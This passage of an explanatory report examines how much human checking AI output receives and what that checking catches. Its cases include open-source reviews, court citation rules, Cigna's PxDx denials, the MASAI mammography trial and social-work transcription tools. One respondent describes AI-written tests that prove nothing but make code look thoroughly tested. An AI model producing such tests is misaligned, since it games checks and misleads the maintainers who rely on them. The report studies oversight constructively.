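The gaps probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned explanation from a human. The gaps are widest where a reviewer has to rely on the author's word. For example, a contributor who reorganises code claims that nothing else has changed, and automatic tests can only partly confirm this.

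Some reviewers have also stopped teaching. One no longer writes long educational comments on what looks like unedited AI output, and instead asks newcomers to first show they understand the change. This saves the reviewer time, but a beginner whose own work looks generated will learn less from the review.

Some projects have turned such conditions into formal rules. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects they examined on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose AI use.

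The paper also cites a study of 294 projects, in which Afroz and colleagues estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. For example, a project that would otherwise have merged half of such contributions would merge about 41%. The merge rate alone doesn't show whether the contributions got worse or overloaded maintainers are turning away good ones.

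### Why careful senders pay too

Clients, courts and maintainers can't tell how carefully AI work was done without checking it, and colleagues who are passed poor AI work have the same problem. A fluent report with full footnotes used to take effort to produce, so its appearance gave the reader some idea of the care behind it. With AI, a report can look like that without the same effort or care.

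An invented example shows how this harms people who do check. A maintainer has ten hours a week and needs one hour to review each pull request. Ten careful contributors send one each, and she reviews them all. Then AI makes it easy for other people to send 20 careless ones that look like theirs. If she picks ten of the 30 at random, each careful contributor's chance of getting a review drops from 100% to 33%, although their work is as good as before.

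Suppose the maintainer now requires everyone to attach evidence of testing, which takes half an hour to prepare. If 15 of the careless senders give up, 15 pull requests remain, and in ten hours she reviews an average of 6.7 careful ones. The rule recovers half of what the project had lost. The careful contributors spend five hours between them preparing the evidence, and the maintainer still spends ten hours reviewing.

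A rule like this stops working once AI can also produce the evidence. One respondent already describes AI-written tests that prove nothing but make the code look thoroughly tested. Reviewers put more trust in behaviour that is harder to fake. A professional response to initial feedback strongly influences how 82% of respondents judge a newcomer, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. But a reviewer has to give that feedback first, which takes some of the time the rule was supposed to save.

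Courts are also adopting conditions for accepting filings. UNC Law Library describes a new American court rule that requires filings to include verification that the legal authorities cited exist and that the citations are accurate. This adds little work for lawyers who already check their citations, but it may be harder for people without a lawyer, who often have no subscription to a legal database.

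Free tools can reduce that burden. Hicks works for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that builds tools for comparing AI output with real court records. Such comparisons are most useful for exposing invented cases, and less useful for catching another mistake Hicks mentions, an argument that subtly hurts the client.

A court can also require extra work only from people who have already caused trouble. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring every filer to certify their use of AI and decided against it. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required certification from their firm for two years. Limiting certification in this way spares careful firms the paperwork, but a court can do it only after someone has caught the first fault.

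## What happens when checking is a paid task with a set time or rate?

The consultant with the warehouse report decides for herself how long to spend checking it. In other jobs, someone else decides in advance how much checking to allow for. A translation agency may set a fee per word, an insurer may allow a number of minutes per case, and a hospital may require two specialists to look at every image. Checking then has a budget, at least on paper, and outsiders can compare what the organisation allowed with how the work turned out.

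### Paid by the word

Translators use the term "post-editing" for correcting a machine's draft. If an agency pays less for post-editing than for translating from scratch, it is basing the lower rate on a guess about how good the drafts will be.

In an invented example, a translator usually earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, which comes to 50 dollars an hour. An agency pays her 6 cents a word to post-edit a machine translation, so a text of 3,000 words earns her 180 dollars instead of 300. She keeps her usual hourly income if she finishes within 3.6 hours. With a good draft, she might finish in 2 hours and earn 90 dollars an hour. If the draft is so bad that she has to retranslate the whole text, she needs 6 hours and earns 30 dollars an hour, which amounts to 2.4 hours of unpaid work at her usual rate.

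The agency pays 180 dollars either way, so when the draft is bad, the translator does some of the checking and rework unpaid, even though the contract hasn't changed. She can protect her income by leaving in sentences that read well but may be wrong. The agency could pay the full rate whenever a text needs retranslating, but someone would have to confirm that the draft was bad enough to need it. Paying by the hour removes the penalty for being careful, but the agency can no longer predict what a text will cost. These sums show what such a contract encourages, not how translators respond to it.

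### 1.2 seconds a claim

The American health insurer Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to sort claims for common tests and treatments. The software compares the procedure code with the patient's diagnosis code. If Cigna considers the procedure necessary for that diagnosis, it pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who can sign off the denial.

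In March 2023, ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", one former Cigna doctor said. PxDx isn't generative AI, and Cigna says it involves no AI at all, but a person still has to approve what the software proposes.

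At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At four minutes each, the time Cigna listed for some more complex reviews, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or nearly 60 doctors working full time for those two months.

The 1.2 seconds seems to be a result of the system's economics rather than a target someone chose. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing a low-cost claim used to cost more than paying it, so Cigna paid. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars because a nurse and then a medical director had to look at it. PxDx made denials cheap enough to be worthwhile. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial, which was too little to pay for the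 old kind of review.

Cigna had therefore been skipping these checks at the expense of whoever funded the health plan. Under PxDx, a patient who thinks a denial is wrong has to find out why it was made and then appeal, so much of the checking shifts to the patient. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, challenged Cigna's denial after he received a 350-dollar bill for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his case and upheld the denial because his records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, although the test was how his doctor had found the deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor's longer look at the case was not enough on its own to correct the error.

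### How many of the denials were wrong?

*AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) reports that customers who appealed a Cigna denial won about 80% of the time. It is unclear whether this figure covers PxDx denials. If it does, and if 5% of patients appealed as Cigna expected, then appeals overturned 4% of all denials and upheld 1%. Nobody appealed the other 95%, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

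Even the 4% may not be mistakes that a more careful doctor would have caught. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, Cigna says its doctors can overturn a denial when an appeal brings new information.

In that filing, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. According to Becker's (*Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*), the company says each unmatched claim is reviewed individually and doctors receive at most 50 at a time.

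In its published rebuttal, Cigna adds that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it sorts this way. The review takes place after treatment, so it can't stop anyone from receiving care, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for the unpaid amount. Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to its own profits.

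This defence of a quick check is partly reasonable. If the list of accepted diagnoses is right and the doctor's office entered the correct code, a medical director has little to add, and a 1.2-second check may do no harm, though the director's signature adds no protection either. If the office entered the wrong code, the director would usually need to open the patient's file to find out, and former employees told ProPublica that medical directors did not see those files.

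Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). A judge must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and on that assumption Drozd accepted that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot oversee the software, PxDx. Cigna had argued that its doctors make the decisions because they use PxDx. Drozd replied, according to Courthouse News, that a health plan requiring a doctor's decision doesn't allow software to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

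Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Drozd dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. He also barred three of the six plaintiffs from pursuing the remaining claims, because they offered no evidence rebutting a Cigna doctor's statement that PxDx had not handled their bills.

By late August 2026, two plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the schedule it proposed, they would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent other patients. The trial date was 30 November 2027, and a similar case was under way in Connecticut. The California court had not yet decided how long the doctors spent or how many denials were wrong.

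### Four minutes a case

Cigna also has doctors review requests one at a time, usually after a nurse has recommended a denial or was unsure. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, examined the spreadsheets that Cigna used in early 2022 to track more than 70 medical directors. The reviews had explicit "handle times" of four minutes for a request to approve an expensive treatment in advance, four and a half for a hospital discharge, and two to five for most drug requests.

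Cigna says these were the average times its doctors took. Debby Day, a medical director who worked there until 2022, says they were maximums. Each doctor also had a score, which Rucker and Armstrong reconstructed. If a doctor completes $n_k$ cases of type $k$, each with handle time $h_k$, and works for a total time $H$ in the month, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k n_k h_k}{H}.$$

This formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors and came within two percentage points for all but one of the others. Cigna says that the journalists' copy of the spreadsheet is inaccurate and that the formula may be too, but it did not explain how.

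In October 2020, Day's managers told her to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. On an eight-hour day of only four-minute cases, she would have to finish 84 cases to reach 70%, which allows 5 minutes 43 seconds for each. If she takes eight minutes per case, she finishes 60 and scores 50%. Finding an error doesn't raise her score, and any time she spends sorting it out lowers it.

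Day says she found many errors. One nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. Another had recommended refusing a neck scan for a patient with a hip injury. In a third case, Cigna had refused to pay for a test because it mistook a patient's toenail fungus for a sexually transmitted disease. People, not AI, wrote these drafts, but checking a prepared recommendation is much the same task.

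These are one doctor's examples, and they don't show how much her faster colleagues missed. Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee" and says it expects thorough and independent reviews. It says it used the spreadsheet mainly to plan staffing, though managers might also use it to discuss a doctor who differed greatly from her peers. In 2019, Day's boss wrote that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. Cigna denies that pay depended on handle times.

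Day and others asked how often appeals overturned the medical directors' decisions, but she says nobody would tell them. Without that figure, she could not show whether her extra minutes were worth the cost. She might have been catching errors that mattered, or taking longer than necessary on most cases and making a difference in a few.

Cigna described its handle times as averages. An average measures how long doctors have spent on reviews, which may differ from how long a good review needs. If doctors hurry to match the average and the company then recalculates it, the allowance shrinks even though the cases are no easier. It is unclear whether Cigna recalculated its times this way.

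### Fewer readings, with the missed cancers counted

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers in Sweden cut the time spent on a check and measured the effects. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) in Swedish breast screening, and the second reading is a check on the first. Because radiologists are in short supply, the researchers tested whether AI could identify the mammograms that need a second reading.

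Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram.

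According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a single radiologist read about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% cut, which is close to the 44% fall in reading workload that the trial reported. This suggests that the workload figure counts readings, not minutes. If radiologists took longer over mammograms that no colleague would see, the saving in working time was smaller than 44%.

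*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which the researchers ran before the final results were in. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The most important result, a comparison of interval cancer rates, took longer. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some grow after the mammogram, but others were already there and the readers missed them, so the interval cancer rate is the closest thing in screening to a residual error rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the comparison. The detection and workload figures below come from *Ten Years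 of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of earlier studies.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
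| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. An 18% rise would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

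The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though it looks more impressive. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It goes up if radiologists find more cancers, whether or not those cancers would ever have caused illness. In the AI group, they found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have been found. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a more hopeful interpretation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

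MASAI also removed most second readings and, at the same time, gave the remaining readers an AI that marked suspicious areas. We can't tell from the trial how well single readers would have done without those marks, so a hospital that cut second readings without adding the AI could not rely on the trial's results.

Other programmes have had similar results. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, and reading work fell by a third, though this was not a randomised trial. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* warns that such gains depend on the AI tool and on how each programme fits it into the workflow. A hospital that changes its software may therefore need to measure the gains again.

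### Notes that someone still has to correct

Social workers write records of their visits, and colleagues later use those records to decide on people's care. AI transcription tools can record a conversation and draft the note. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and data, shows that 85 UK local authorities use such tools in social care, according to the Christian charity CARE (2026). CARE adds that 98% of family doctors have access to one through a single software platform, though they may not all use it.

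For this research, the Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, as well as senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools. The interviews took place in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care. Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers said the tools brought meaningful benefits. Many reported saving time.

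The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust* quotes the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, as claiming that AI could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". The Institute saw a pressing need for evidence on how such tools worked in practice.

The tools also make serious mistakes. CARE mentions reports of official records that wrongly included warnings of suicidal thoughts. The social worker who made the visit is best placed to notice such errors, since colleagues who read the file later were not there. But she has to check the note while she still remembers the conversation. If she reads Monday's note on Friday, after a dozen more visits, she may have to listen to the recording again, which could take as long as the visit did.

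The social worker is responsible for checking the AI output. Community Care's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* reports that social workers carry full responsibility despite a lack of training and guidance. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that views varied widely on how accurate the tools are and who is responsible for overseeing them. According to DIGIT, the Institute found that frontline workers were having to deal with the new risks on their own. Social workers therefore seem to fit the checking into their existing workload, although a particular council may well allow time for it.

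The danger is that councils will turn the promised time saving into a target. To use invented figures again, suppose a note used to take an hour and a council now plans for half an hour. If drafting and careful correction take 40 minutes, a social worker with 20 notes a week is 3 hours 20 minutes short. She can work late, see people for less time, or correct the notes less carefully. If the council also gives her more cases because it assumes she has saved time, the shortfall grows.

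Interviews with 39 people can't establish how often this happens, how long correction takes or how many errors remain afterwards. Councils could measure the time and the remaining errors, but Government Technology reports that their evaluations focus on efficiency and not on the effect on people who receive care. A council that measures only speed will count a skipped correction as time saved, as with Lijo's careless analyst.

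Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute thinks AI note-taking tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with the people they look after (*Scribe and prejudice?*, 2026). She says this depends on proper review of the notes and on better regulation, testing and guidance. If review takes up some of the saved hours, councils have to subtract that time before deciding how much is left for visits.

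### Where the number comes from

The Swedish researchers decided how large a rise in interval cancers they would tolerate, cut the number of readings, and then counted the cancers. Cigna's score, as the journalists reconstructed it, is based on cases and hours but not errors. The translator's fee in the invented example depends on a guess about draft quality, and the councils' evaluations mostly measure time. These examples may suggest that a checking budget helps when someone bases it on measured errors, and can become a formality when it comes from a target for speed or output.

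That is probably right, but the evidence is thin. MASAI is the only one of these cases with a measured effect on quality, and its budget went down. The trial suggests that less human time can be enough if the second readings go to the riskiest tenth of mammograms and the readers have AI support. It doesn't show that a bigger budget catches more errors.

Cigna and the Swedish programme also have different incentives. A screening programme exists to find cancers, and its staff gain nothing from missing one. When an insurer wrongly denies a claim and the patient doesn't appeal, the insurer or its clients save money. An insurer might therefore keep its reviews short even if it had measured the errors. But very few PxDx denials may be wrong, in which case a few seconds would be enough, whatever Cigna's reason for keeping reviews that short.

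Cigna could audit these denials by picking 1,000 at random and giving independent doctors the full patient files, without telling them what the first doctor decided. At 20 minutes a case, the audit would take about 333 hours, more than three times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials.

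## Does more time, pay or accountability lead to more errors caught?

MASAI cut readings and added AI support together, whereas other experiments change one condition at a time, such as how reviewers are paid, how accurate the AI seems or how much time reviewers have. Most of these changes affect how much people rely on AI, but they have a smaller and less consistent effect on how many errors people catch. Some also cause more false alarms, in which a reviewer rejects a sound output.

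### Pay

As in the model of Huang and colleagues, a worker may accept an AI's answer even when her own would be better, because accepting takes less effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a condition. Let $P_{AI}$ be the chance that the AI is right and $P_H$ the chance that she would be. She earns $\gamma$ for a correct answer, loses $\beta$ for a wrong one, and spends effort worth $\lambda$ if she works it out herself. She does at least as well by accepting whenever

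$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

Suppose a worker earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer herself at 1 penny. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 63% of the time.

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus $\theta$ for correct answers that she works out herself. The condition becomes

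$$P_{AI} \ge P_H + \frac{\theta P_H - \lambda}{\gamma + \beta}.$$

If the bonus $\theta$ equals $\lambda / P_H$, which is 1.25 pence here, she accepts only when the AI is at least as accurate as she is. A larger bonus makes her reject an AI that is more accurate than she is.

In the experiment, 180 people in the United States had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or chose their own from 16 categories. The three groups had 60 people each and the same maximum pay of £1.80.

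| Result | No bonus: 6p per correct answer | Flat bonus: 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | Targeted bonus: 3p, plus 6p if solved alone where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
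| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but neither improved overall accuracy much. Many people in the flat-bonus group chose to solve a photograph themselves and then entered the AI's answer. They did this 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they had done it for the money.

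The targeted bonus looks more promising, with a gain of 7.4 percentage points on the photographs where people usually beat the AI. The paper reports this gain as highly significant, but its standardised effect of only 0.25 means that individual scores varied by about 30 points. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary comparison could not rule out chance. The paper's test gives some participants more weight than others, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

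The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 15.4 correct answers per person in five minutes, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. An employer might accept that trade if errors are expensive, but would have to budget for the slower pace and know where the AI is weak. The bonus also rewards redoing the task, which usually costs more than checking the AI's output.

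A much larger experiment found no benefit from a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures so they could control the errors. Half the workers could earn an extra 0.75 pounds by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. The bonus averaged only 7.5 pence per eligible worker, on top of a fee of 1.95 pounds, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of larger bonuses.

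The results suggest a limit to what bonuses can do, because a bonus may persuade reviewers to look harder but doesn't teach them the reporting rules they need to spot some errors. Participants corrected 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those where seeing the fault required understanding the rules.

### More accurate AI and rarer faults

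The models of Huang and colleagues and of Catalini, Hui and Wu suggest that people check less as AI improves. Dell'Acqua found signs of this in an early experiment with recruiters and called it "falling asleep at the wheel", according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

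Wrong suggestions clearly did harm, but every radiologist saw the same run of correct ones first, so the study can't show how much that run contributed to the harm. Beck and colleagues showed half their participants three correct suggestions first and the other half three wrong ones, and this made no difference to how they handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, though, and a company's staff might see hundreds.

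A more accurate AI also makes faults rarer, and there is better evidence that this alone makes people miss a larger share of them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students judged which white blood cells were cancerous. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, although they knew the 10% figure in advance.

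Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each person misses 51% of faults and the majority decides, a group does slightly worse than one person. Three reviewers who can each stop an item would miss only 13% if their mistakes were independent, but they would also raise more false alarms. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because everyone leans towards answering "no" when faults are rare.

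Epping and colleagues then tried to correct this bias in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. In the images that needed labels, 20% of cells were cancerous. A third of the images each person saw had known answers, and the platform told people whether they had labelled those correctly. The researchers made either 20% or 50% of the known-answer cells cancerous. With 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels but raised more false alarms.

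That change made people more willing to answer "yes", which may be worthwhile if a missed fault is far worse than a false alarm. Asking for probabilities and correcting them helped more. In the 20% condition, the majority answer from nine people answering yes or no missed about 28% of cancerous cells. When the nine gave probabilities instead, and the researchers corrected these using the known answers, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. The participants were labelling images, not checking AI drafts, but a firm could collect and correct reviewers' probabilities in much the same way.

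### More time

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology staff. The staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates on screen. In both rounds, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

The researchers counted how often staff crossed from the right side of an important threshold, 25% tumour cells, to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But these mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all images, staff also moved closer to the AI's estimate when they had less time.

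With 19 cases on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in wrong verdicts. A firm that counted only wrong verdicts would still conclude from this result that hurrying is harmless. The 7% is a share of all estimates, not of the AI's errors, so it isn't a detection rate. Some people may also have changed their minds over two weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI.

The AI helped on average despite these mistakes. With the countdown, it cut the average error from 15.3 points to 12.2, below the 13.6 that staff achieved alone without a countdown. An employer could therefore give staff less time, add AI and see better average results, even as staff relied more on the AI when it was wrong.

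More time can also lead people to accept more AI advice, which helps only if the advice is right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an earlier experiment in which people with longer to decide were more likely to switch from their first decision to the AI's recommendation.

Beck and colleagues recorded how long people chose to spend, and found almost no correlation between total time and accuracy. Participants spent 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so they didn't slow down for errors. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower participants missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. The study didn't assign these times, so the slower participants may simply have been more careful.

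### Accountability and stakes

People seem likely to check more carefully if they have to answer for the result, but it matters what they are accountable for and to whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. The lawyers in *Lacey* answered to a court, but each still assumed that someone else had checked the citations.

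*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used specialists on tasks from their own field. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments arose because participants had no reason to review the AI's advice properly.

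Specialists also know more, so their better results may have little to do with motivation. Wrong suggestions misled some of the radiologists and pathologists in the experiments above, even though they were specialists doing familiar work. No patient depended on their answers, so they might have been more careful in a clinic.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer to decide but were no better at telling good AI advice from bad. They accepted slightly more wrong advice, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They may have seen the AI as the safer choice because they had more to lose.

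When others can see how much a worker relies on AI, she may become too reluctant to use it. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was right 85% of the time, more often than any worker alone. Every worker improved with its recommendations, but the gains were smaller when others could see their reliance on it. This visibility also meant that a quarter of the workers who would otherwise have used the AI to outperform the AI alone no longer did so. These workers were accountable for using the AI, not for missing its errors. If a manager monitored how often staff overrule the AI, they could instead become afraid to reject its output even when it is wrong.

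### Making the check easier

A firm can also change what a check costs the person doing it. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Jarmak summarises five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat overreliance as a choice between costs and benefits. People engaged more with the AI's output when checking it was cheaper or the stakes were higher. (The result on stakes sits awkwardly with *Raising the Stakes*, where people spent longer but judged no better.)

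This helps explain why explanations of AI output have produced mixed results. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. For the warehouse report, a link to the exact clause of a lease lets the consultant confirm the rent in a minute. A paragraph on why the rent is plausible gives her more to read but no source to check the rent against.

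*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested AI-written explanations in different styles. The style changed how often people followed the AI, but not how accurate their decisions were. People were especially good at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw no explanation. The most persuasive style made people much slower, so longer times in a log would not have meant better decisions.

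Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. Jarmak cites a 199-participant experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of interruption reduced overreliance where explanations had failed. Deciding first also takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer has to do at least part of the task herself.

The effort needed to report a fault matters too. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A firm that makes reviewers fix every fault they find gives them a reason to find fewer. It could instead have someone else fix the faults they flag, though reviewers might then flag more sound drafts as well.

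### When most of the time goes on checking

The X-ray example from Huang and colleagues shows how much checking time can produce how little detection. Their clinician was right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. Any gain over the AI alone has to come from errors that the clinician noticed and then corrected, so the implied detection rate is

$$\phi = \frac{0.395 - 0.368}{(1 - 0.368) \times 0.447} \approx 0.096.$$

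The paper's own figure for the share of AI errors noticed is 9.3%, because it uses unrounded success rates. Out of 38 cases, the clinician alone was correct in 17, the AI alone in 14, and the two together in 15. Adding the clinician therefore corrected one more case than the AI alone, which was wrong in 24. Since the clinician alone succeeds in only 44.7% of cases, one successful correction implies about 2.2 errors noticed, or 9.3% of 24.

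Huang and colleagues attribute about 91% of the assisted time to checking and the rest to redoing cases. According to the fitted model, the clinician would still catch only about 10% of errors if they checked for as long as they did on the slowest recorded case. More time would hardly help a clinician like this, who would need better training or an AI whose errors are easier to see.

But this is one clinician and 38 cases, and the detection rate depends on a single X-ray. If the clinician had got one more right with the AI, the rate would have doubled to 18.6%, and with one fewer it would have been zero. An X-ray counted as right only if all 14 diagnoses were right, so the clinician got no credit for fixing one of two AI mistakes. The 91% is also inferred. Nobody observed what the clinician was doing, and the model counts as checking any time left after subtracting its estimate of the time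 spent redoing cases. The example shows that a clinician can spend a long time checking and still catch few errors, but it doesn't show that this is usual.

### How to test a checking budget

None of these studies links an organisation's checking budget to the share of faults its reviewers catch. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging human oversight by how far it reduces harm. They list the time available for review among the conditions that affect oversight, but don't measure how that time affects harm reduction.

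Some studies come close to answering this question. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems with almost the same accuracy. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target. The comparison shows how much work people must review to reach a given reliability, but not whether they catch more errors when they have more time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation for the American food assistance programme, relates the cost of review to the number of errors corrected. However, it assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that the AI flags (with 60% and 100% as alternatives), a percentage that a budget experiment would have to measure.

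An organisation could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known faults in its normal review queue. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on an AI checker, which found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into scientific papers. For human reviewers, the planted faults should be real AI errors from earlier audits, including missing facts and bad assumptions as well as wrong numbers. Otherwise the test could measure only how well reviewers catch the faults that are easiest to spot.

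The firm would randomly assign teams to spend 5, 10 or 20 minutes checking each draft. To compare budgeted checking with absorbed checking, some of the 20-minute teams would get lower output targets to make room for the checking, while others would have to fit it into their existing workload. The review software should record when people have a draft open, since staff under pressure may report 20 minutes but spend eight.

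The firm would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer can catch every planted fault by rejecting everything. It should also audit some drafts that reviewers approve, to find unplanted faults they missed. Jarmak recommends including the kinds of cases where a checking system is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work.

To distinguish reliably between detection rates of 40% and 60%, the firm would need about 100 planted faults for each time allowance, and perhaps 200 because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar. With one planted fault in every 50 drafts, 200 faults would require 10,000 drafts per allowance. A large insurer or software company could manage this, but a small consulting firm couldn't. Planting faults more often would shorten the experiment, but would probably make them easier to catch because they would be less rare.

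Staff should know that the firm plants faults in some drafts, but not where, and the software must stop those drafts from reaching a client. Knowing about the test will probably make reviewers more careful, so detection rates may be higher than normal. This should affect the comparison between teams less, since all of them would know about the test.

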